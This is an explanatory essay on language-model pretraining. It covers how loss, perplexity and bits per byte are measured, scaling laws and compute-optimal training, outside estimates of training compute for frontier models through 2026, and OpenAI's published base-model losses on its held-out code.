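# Pretraining Data, Scale and the Gap Between Frontier Pretrained Models

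## What pretraining is and how a pretrained model is measured

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of making a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents. A developer runs a neural network over a very large body of text (web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code) and adjusts it until it is good at predicting what comes next. Later stages turn the pretrained model into a product, building on the knowledge and skill it gained in pretraining. Judging whether one developer's pretrained models are ahead of another's requires a number for how well a model predicts text and a way to convert a difference in that number into a difference in computing power or time.

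### From tokens to a finished model

Language models process text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Before training begins, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, gives a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. At each position, the network uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Because the next token in the text is the right answer, developers can train on trillions of tokens without paying anyone to label them.

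Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained in how to behave toward a user. Post-training teaches this. It includes instruction tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.

Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as continued next-token prediction on a selected blend of data, with a larger share of mathematics, code, long documents and question-and-answer text. Developers keep some of the general pretraining data in the blend so that the model does not lose what it learned earlier. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) ranks pretraining first by amount of data, mid-training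 second and post-training last. Microsoft's model was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 3.55 trillion.

The term "mid-training" is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes it as reportedly originating in an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and Tu and colleagues found that developers use it for rather different things. Microsoft AI counts mid-training as part of making the base model. This matters for comparisons because adding code late in training tends to improve a model's predictions of code, and a published figure for a "base model" may or may not include that stage.

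### Loss and perplexity

Researchers score a base model by recording the probability it assigns to each actual next token in held-out data, meaning text they kept out of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for instance, held out 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens. At every step the model receives the true preceding text rather than its own earlier predictions, so an early mistake is unlikely to compound.

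The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The train" and continues " came", " to", " a", and a model gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average, 1.386, is the model's loss on this snippet in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which here is e^1.386, or about 4. A choice among four equally likely tokens at each step would have the same perplexity.

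Loss and log-perplexity are therefore the same quantity, and OpenAI uses the term log-perplexity for the figures it has published on its base models. Lower is better. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

With base-2 logarithms, the same probabilities come to 1, 2 and 3 bits, or six bits in total. A compression program that used the model's predictions could store those three tokens in about six bits, which is why researchers often describe pretraining as training a compressor.

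A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so its loss on program code differs from its loss on news articles, and one can't be used in place of the other. Loss also doesn't capture most of what happens after pretraining. OpenAI points out that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, does not lower perplexity, although it greatly increases what the model can do.

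### Why the tokenizer gets in the way

A second model's tokenizer might split the same snippet into six short tokens instead of three. If this model gives the whole snippet the same probability as the first did, 1 in 64, its total loss is again six bits. That total is now averaged over six tokens, so the loss is one bit (0.693 nats) per token and the perplexity is 2. Both figures are half the first model's, although the two models predicted the text equally well.

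The usual remedy is to divide by something that does not depend on the tokenizer. Computers store text in bytes, one for each ordinary English letter or space, and the byte count is the same however anyone cuts the text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from a loss in nats per token:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (loss ÷ ln 2)

The snippet has ten bytes, counting the spaces. The formula gives 3/10 × 1.386/0.693 = 0.6 bits per byte for the first model and 6/10 × 0.693/0.693 = 0.6 for the second.

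Two developers can compare their losses directly if they use the same tokenizer and test on the same text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made this point when Microsoft reported a loss on OpenAI's own held-out data. He added that comparisons across other laboratories might need bits per byte and different test sets. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

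Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, although many papers call it "tokenizer-agnostic". They consider untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. With a larger vocabulary, such a model uses more bits per token but needs fewer tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, untrained models with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens get the best score. Two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte on this test.

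The paper also proves that the flaw can't be fully fixed, because no metric can meet three requirements at once: ranking the true distribution of text strictly first, giving identical predictions identical scores, and giving all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte fails only the last. So it is a fair measure of how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text, but a less clean measure of how much the model itself has learned.

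### Compute and the scaling law

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, which the field counts in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple rule gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derive the factor of six by counting operations per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The rule leaves out some of the computation for handling long passages, which is small for large models on short texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token, N counts only the active parameters. Microsoft's model has about 35 billion active parameters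 out of roughly a trillion.

More compute brings lower loss, and it does so regularly enough that researchers can fit a formula to a series of smaller runs and predict a larger one:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss. A and α are fitted constants, with A setting the overall size of the second term and α setting how fast it shrinks as compute grows. E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain however much compute a developer used. Some loss remains because text is not fully predictable. After "The train came to a", the next word could be "halt", "stop" or "bridge", and no amount of training will determine which one a particular author wrote. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret E as an estimate of the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability. The second term then approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence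 between the true distribution and the model's, which is the extra loss from predicting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. This interpretation assumes that a large enough network with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly.

Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it by extending the curve past the last data point. Its value depends on the text and the tokenizer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists fitted values for web text from 1.68 to 2.01 nats per token. For one set of training runs, the original analysis gave 1.69, and other researchers got 1.8 when they refitted the same data.

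That uncertainty would hardly matter if the curve were steep, but it is very flat. From the original fit Gundlach and colleagues derive the compute it takes to reach a given loss, for models that use their budget in the best way:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (L − 1.69)^6.5

By this formula, reducing the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about six times the compute, and reducing it from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly thirteen times. A small difference in loss between two models can thus correspond to a very large difference in compute, especially when both losses are close to the floor. If the floor were 1.8 and nothing else changed, the step from 2.0 to 1.9 would take about ninety times the compute, though a proper refit would also change the exponent and soften the effect. Any estimate that converts a difference in loss into a ratio of compute is therefore also sensitive to the value of the floor.

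### Dividing a budget between size and data

The rule C = 6ND leaves a choice open. The same compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. Training is compute-optimal when the split gives the lowest loss the budget allows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for that split by training more than 400 models. In one of their methods they fixed the compute, trained models of different sizes with it and plotted the final losses, which formed a valley with the best size at the bottom. In another they fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

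L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A and α have different values here than in L(C). The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. The table applies the fitted constants, as given by Gundlach and colleagues, to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, a smaller model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
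|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Hoffmann and colleagues, who count operations in more detail, treat the compute budgets of Gopher and Chinchilla as equal. Gopher was so large that its finite size added almost nothing to its loss, but its limited training data added more. The paper recommends increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

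The optimal ratio varies with model design. Microsoft AI puts the optimal region for its own mixture-of-experts design at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. Most developers also don't aim for 20 to 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget, and that a developer also has to pay for running the model afterwards. Each token a model reads or writes in use takes about 2N operations, so a smaller model is cheaper to run.

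Under the formula, a model of 10 billion parameters would need about 14.5 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla's predicted loss, if the curve holds that far beyond the runs it was fitted to. Training the smaller model would take about one and a half times Chinchilla's compute, but running it would take a seventh as much per token. For a product with many users, the compute saved in use soon exceeds the extra training compute.

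This practice is called overtraining, and it is common. Microsoft AI says its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter because its models are heavily used. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a range of hundreds to thousands for recent production systems. An overtrained model has a higher loss than its developer could have reached with the same compute, so its loss alone understates what the developer can build.

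### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Developers also lower the loss without using more compute, through a better network design, a better optimizer or better data. A compute multiplier expresses such an improvement in terms of compute. Microsoft AI, which calls it efficiency gain, first trains models with the existing method at several scales and fits a scaling law to the results. It then trains a model with the new method and uses the fitted curve to estimate how much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. The multiplier is that estimate divided by the compute the new method used. A value of 1.3 means the old method would need 30 percent more compute.

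Effective compute is actual compute times the multiplier. By the formula above, the old method needs about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a loss of 1.9. If a new method reaches the same loss with 7 × 10²³ FLOP, its multiplier is 2. If the developer then scales the new method up tenfold, to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, effective compute is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times that of the old method run at 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A factor of ten comes from more hardware and money, and a factor of two from the better method.

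The last step assumes that the multiplier is still 2 at ten times the scale, which may not be true. Microsoft AI tests every change at a series of increasing model sizes because apparent gains often fade as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier as a function of compute because some improvements are worth more at large scale than at small.

The answer also depends on which resource is counted. In Microsoft's tests, one alternative network layout scored 1.03 against the company's own design when measured by operations, and 0.82 when measured by training time. The choice of reference method matters too, so two figures for effective compute are comparable only if they use the same one.

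## How much compute went into pretraining

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took roughly 10²¹ FLOP to train. The largest models of 2026 probably took about a million times as much. Developers have published little about how compute grew in between. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and how much text it was trained on, but has not disclosed either for its later flagship models. Most figures in the table are therefore outside estimates, and some could be several times too high or too low.

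| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10²¹ | Outside estimate |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | OpenAI disclosed size and token count |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate from leaked hardware details |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | probably 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate, hardware unknown |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate |
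| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | Outside judgment, no figure |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Outside estimates, chip count assumed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁷ | OpenAI disclosed a chip count, the rest is assumed |

For the older models, total training compute and pretraining compute are almost equal. Until late 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of training compute, so the total for a 2026 model is only an upper limit on its pretraining compute.

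### Estimating a run from outside

Epoch AI is a research organization that keeps a large database of AI models, and it explains its methods in *Estimation*. Where a developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule C = 6ND gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Where those numbers are missing, outsiders work from the hardware:

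C = number of chips × speed of each chip × time × utilization

The chips are usually GPUs, which were originally designed for computer graphics and now do most AI training. Manufacturers publish each chip's peak speed. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that a training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

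GPT-4 is a good case to work through. Leaked figures analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites, suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 95 days is 8.2 million seconds. At 35 percent utilization:

25,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × (8.2 × 10⁶) × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

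This agrees with the figure of around 2 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*. The Astral Codex Ten post *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* uses a rounder 10²⁵. Varying utilization across its usual range changes the answer only from 1.8 to 3.1 × 10²⁵, so the main risk is that the leak is wrong. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 in its "speculative" class, for which it gives a 90 percent interval of a factor of 31 in either direction.

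Precision is another source of error. Chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits or in 8, and recent ones run about twice as fast with 8. The rule C = 6ND counts operations the same way in both formats, and Epoch AI makes no adjustment for precision. An outsider who has the right chips and dates but guesses the wrong format will therefore be off by about a factor of two.

When hardware details are missing too, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. It warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since they were derived from such scores. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which charts Epoch AI's data, separates the figures developers reported from Epoch AI's estimates.

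### Two estimates for Claude Mythos

For Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, outsiders had no leak to work from. Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, first guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP from Anthropic's overall supply of compute, then lowered this to about 5 × 10²⁶. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, started from Rainier, a data center complex that Amazon built for Anthropic. In November 2025 it had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Running flat out with 8-bit numbers, the whole site could do 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month. Greenblatt supposed that Anthropic trained for three months on a third of the site at 30 percent utilization:

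(1.7 × 10²⁷) × 3 × 1/3 × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A commenter under the essay estimated from electric power instead, and thought about 10²⁷ was reasonable for both Mythos and "Spud", the code name of the model OpenAI was then developing. The leading companies each had one to two gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025, and 300 megawatts of that would run about 300,000 Trainium2 chips.

| | Greenblatt | Commenter |
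|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips in the run | about 167,000 | about 300,000 |
| Combined peak speed, 8-bit (FLOP per second) | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Duration | 3 months | 3 months |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% |
| Result (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The larger number of chips accounts for a factor of 1.8 and the higher utilization for a factor of 1.3. Together they explain almost all of the difference. Greenblatt chose the lower utilization, guessing that Trainium2 is harder to use efficiently. There is little reason to prefer either chip count, because Anthropic has not said how many chips it used. Both estimates also assume three months of 8-bit training, so an error in either assumption would shift both in the same direction. If the training used 16-bit numbers, both estimates would fall by about half.

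The commenter also checked whether a model could make good use of 10²⁷ FLOP. At 120 tokens per active parameter, which is within Microsoft AI's range for its own design, a compute-optimal run of that size would train a model with about 1.2 trillion active parameters on 144 trillion tokens. In the commenter's view, Mythos and Spud were plausibly the first models that large, because hardware that could serve them had only recently arrived. This makes the higher figure possible, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic spent that much.

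*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) gives the same figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for "probably Mythos 5". Both figures are probably Vladimir Nesov's estimate, because other participants in the discussion under Greenblatt's essay address the commenter as Vladimir, and the commenter's reasoning closely matches Nesov's essay. Nesov also supposes that Mythos 5 used at most four times the pretraining compute of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Since the best number of active parameters grows with the square root of compute, Mythos 5 would then have at most twice as many as Opus 4. Its price per input token is twice that of Opus 4.6, which is consistent with this estimate, though the price also includes a profit margin that Anthropic chooses.

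### The pause of 2023 to 2025

Each whole-number GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before. Across the industry, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have risen more than fiftyfold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. But Epoch AI estimates that most leading models of that period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

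The largest training runs kept growing. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data is Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as a hundred times larger than Grok 4, the largest run at the time, which puts Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But these models were not clearly better than competitors that had used much less compute, so for two years the best models were mostly not the ones with the largest training runs.

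Estimates differ on how flat the period was. Nesov's figures imply about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4o, which he thinks later served as the base for o3. That is roughly nine times GPT-4's compute, whereas Epoch AI puts o3 at "less than three times" GPT-4. Even on Nesov's account, OpenAI probably overtrained GPT-4o, so the extra compute would have improved its predictions less than one would expect from the raw figure.

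A shortage of chips is the simplest explanation for the pause. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months, more than OpenAI had, even though an H100 is roughly three times as good as the A100s used for GPT-4. Even the smaller run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company also needed chips to run experiments and serve its users. By one estimate, serving alone used 44 percent of its compute.

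The chips also have to be close together, because training across distant sites is less efficient, and very few sites were big enough. This limit eased quickly. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 in a month. Three months at that rate is at least 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

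Large models are also expensive to serve, because they need more operations per token and enough memory to hold the whole model. A standard server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory. A model that does not fit has to be spread over several servers, and the connections between servers are much slower than those inside one. The commenter under Greenblatt's essay argued that doubling a model's size makes it somewhat smarter, but can triple its cost if it no longer fits comfortably on the hardware. Nvidia's newer GB200 racks link 72 chips and hold about 14 terabytes, which removes much of the penalty. Another participant objected that by mid-2025 Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing, already had about as much capacity in the newer generation of chips as in the older one, so OpenAI need not have designed GPT-5 around old servers. Epoch AI is unsure how much serving costs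 mattered, because a developer can train a large model and then use it to teach a smaller, cheaper one.

From September 2024, developers could also improve a model more cheaply with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models used to get much more out of a given base model. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance. The factor of ten is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The techniques also help much more with mathematics and code than with tasks whose answers are hard to check.

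Savings on this scale could not last, because post-training compute was growing so fast. By one estimate, it could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from one percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and each further increase would then take as much compute as a larger pretraining run. Some of this growth may have happened sooner than Epoch AI's illustration suggests. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that reinforcement learning for o3 had already taken about as much GPU time as the pretraining of GPT-4.

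GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretrained model, also disappointed many people. You believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw that as a disaster. This disappointment, along with reports that developers were running out of good text, convinced many observers that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

GPT-4.5 was a poor test of that idea, though. Greenblatt points out that it was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, and that OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to it very effectively, because reinforcement learning is awkward on a model of that size. People were comparing it with smaller models with much better post-training. Grok 3 was also a poor test. It seems to have been well below the compute-optimal size for its budget, and Greenblatt suspects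 that xAI's methods were weaker than those of the leading companies.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not disclosed the hardware behind GPT-4.5. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, about the largest a developer had in 2024, would do around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months with 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization. This estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million.

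If GPT-5 had followed the scaling pattern of earlier GPTs, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor. The reasons for the pause in scaling explain why OpenAI wanted to concentrate on post-training, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself and get the benefits of both larger pretraining and better post-training.

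Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because it was short of time. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial is slower and uses more compute on a larger model. It also needs many good practice tasks, which take time to design. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's lead in coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI could scale post-training on a smaller model by August 2025, but probably not on one the size of GPT-4.5.

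The argument is convincing, but it is an inference from OpenAI's circumstances and covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, it is debatable whether that model's compute should also count.

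### GPT-6 and the other models of 2026

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A year later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said its training run was the company's largest ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If "largest" refers to compute, the prediction was right.

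The statement doesn't specify how much of the run was pretraining. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss internal details when asked whether Astra was a newly pretrained model. He did say that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment, which suggests substantial work beyond next-token prediction.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that about 100,000 or more GPUs from the Grace Blackwell line, which includes the GB200, were used. Epoch AI's figures for a hypothetical cluster of GB200s imply about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU, which corresponds to calculations with 8-bit numbers. The only figure for the duration, 90 to 120 days, comes from Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra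 con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), which gives no source for it. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion doesn't independently confirm the chip count or duration, because it multiplies those same figures by an hourly price.

With those inputs and a utilization of 30 to 50 percent, the run comes to between 1.2 and 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, the total would be half that. Reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining, so a run with a large share of it would be toward the lower end of the range.

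Astra therefore probably used 30 to 130 times as much compute as GPT-4, three and a half years later. Fivefold annual growth would have given about 280 times as much. In 2025 Greenblatt expected compute to grow more slowly, by around 3.5 times a year, with spending growing 2.6 times and compute per dollar 1.35 times. That would give about 80 times as much, well within the range. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* breaks down Epoch AI's data and attributes a factor of about 1.5 a year in the older trend to longer training runs. Greenblatt doubted that runs could keep getting longer, because a developer that trains for longer has to wait longer to use its newest methods.

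You's 2025 estimate was that no new pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If Nesov is right about Mythos, that was too cautious, but by Greenblatt's figure Mythos did not reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra may have used more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total but less than that in pretraining.

Less is known about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released between GPT-5 and Astra. CalcSnippets' *OpenAI's 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story* reports that OpenAI said it trained the model on GB200 systems at Abilene, the same Texas site. Nesov thinks GPT-5.5 may also have reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or that its base model would reach that total with further training for GPT-5.6. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was training a model at Abilene that he expected to be the best in the world. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects such remarks, interprets this as a reference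 to Astra, but he could also have meant GPT-5.5. If he meant Astra, its training was under way almost six months before release, and Infobae's figure of 90 to 120 days would cover only part of it.

No comparable estimate appears to exist for Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Company-wide spending is easier to track. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. These totals also include experiments and serving customers, so a company can quadruple its spending without enlarging its largest pretraining run.

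## The prediction error of OpenAI's base models, 2022 to 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models from GPT-3.5 onward in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Unlike estimates of training compute, these losses directly measure how well the models predict text. OpenAI published them to support a proposal that developers agree on shared limits to development, and cross those limits only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

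### What OpenAI measured

The test text is OpenAI's source code. The Hindustan Times describes it as a fixed, held-out snapshot, meaning that every model is tested on the same files and OpenAI keeps those files out of training. The company was already using its code to test models in early 2025. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's researchers judged GPT-4.5 by held-out sources such as the "monorepo", the single repository that holds the company's code. They had grown wary of public benchmarks because web training data often contains the questions, or something close to them.

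Pachocki chose code because prediction error on code is the measure OpenAI relies on most to gauge progress in pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

The three-decimal values in the table are reported readings of OpenAI's chart. Three of them agree with rounded figures in Pachocki's text. The text gives no figure for GPT-5.4 or the unreleased model, so those two values are less certain. For four other models there is only a comparison.

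| Model | Date | Loss (nats per token) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.986 | Pachocki's text gives about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | Pachocki's text gives about 0.91 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | similar to GPT-5.5 | Mowshowitz's reading of the chart |
| GPT-5.2 | late 2025 | little different from GPT-4 | Mowshowitz's reading of the chart |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.871 | Reported chart value only |
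| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | similar to GPT-4.5 | Mowshowitz's reading of the chart |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | roughly 0.82 | Microsoft's comparison with its own model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | Pachocki's text gives about 0.76 for an unnamed model |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | Reported chart value only |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is indirect. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model and described Sol's figure as roughly similar. The date for GPT-6.2 comes from Willison (2026), a software developer's blog that described the first reactions to the model on November 17.

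Small differences in loss produce large differences in the probability of a whole passage. GPT-4's loss of 0.913 means that it gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent on average (the geometric mean, e^−0.913). For GPT-6.2, the average is about 47 percent. These probabilities multiply across tokens, so GPT-6.2 gives a 100-token passage of the code about four million times the probability that GPT-4 does. A compression program built on GPT-6.2 would store the same code in about 17 percent less space than one built on GPT-4.

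### Three flat years and a steep fall

The loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The chart values support this, since GPT-5.4's loss is only 0.042 below GPT-4's after about three years. GPT-6.2 came less than a year after GPT-5.4, and its loss is a further 0.110 lower.

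Pretraining can improve even when the loss stays flat. A developer makes progress if it matches an old model's loss with a smaller model, which costs less to run. OpenAI probably did some of this, if Nesov is right that it overtrained GPT-4o. It also built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. So Mowshowitz's conclusion holds for how well the base models predicted code, but it probably understates how much OpenAI learned about pretraining in those years.

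GPT-4.5 is the exception. Mowshowitz puts its loss at about that of GPT-5.5, so in February 2025 OpenAI had a base model that its regular releases did not match until 2026. By this measure, the larger training run did improve the base model, even though people were disappointed with the finished model.

The similar losses of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are a little odd. Nesov thinks GPT-5.5 may have used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times the usual estimates for GPT-4.5. With that much more compute and another year of research, one would expect GPT-5.5 to have a clearly lower loss. Perhaps OpenAI used the extra compute and research to make a smaller model as good as a larger one, or perhaps Nesov's figure is too high; the loss alone isn't enough to tell.

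In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, takes the whole chart as evidence that pretraining kept improving while reinforcement learning got the attention. He had argued this the year before with much less evidence. In late 2025, OpenAI's regular releases alone looked much like a plateau, and the case for continued improvement rested on GPT-4.5. It now rests mostly on the 2026 models.

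Pachocki attributes the steep fall in error in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Earlier statements from the company fit this account. At the release of GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent AI progress "surprisingly slow" and told reporters to expect extremely significant improvements in the medium term (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). Brockman said in a podcast that the model came at the end of two years of research. Pachocki's promise came before most of the fall, so it is better evidence of a long-running plan than an explanation given afterwards, although executives often promise large improvements.

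It is unclear from the account how much of the fall came from research and how much from compute. On a plot against time, both produce the same downward line. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate them. If OpenAI had only used more compute with the same method, all the models would lie on one smooth curve, and better methods would appear as points below it.

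Plotting against time also makes the recent slope look slightly too steep, because the chart uses release dates for released models and an evaluation date for the internal one. A released model has usually gone through months of post-training and testing since its pretraining ended, while OpenAI could evaluate the internal model as soon as it was ready. The last two points are therefore closer together than they would be if every date marked the end of pretraining.

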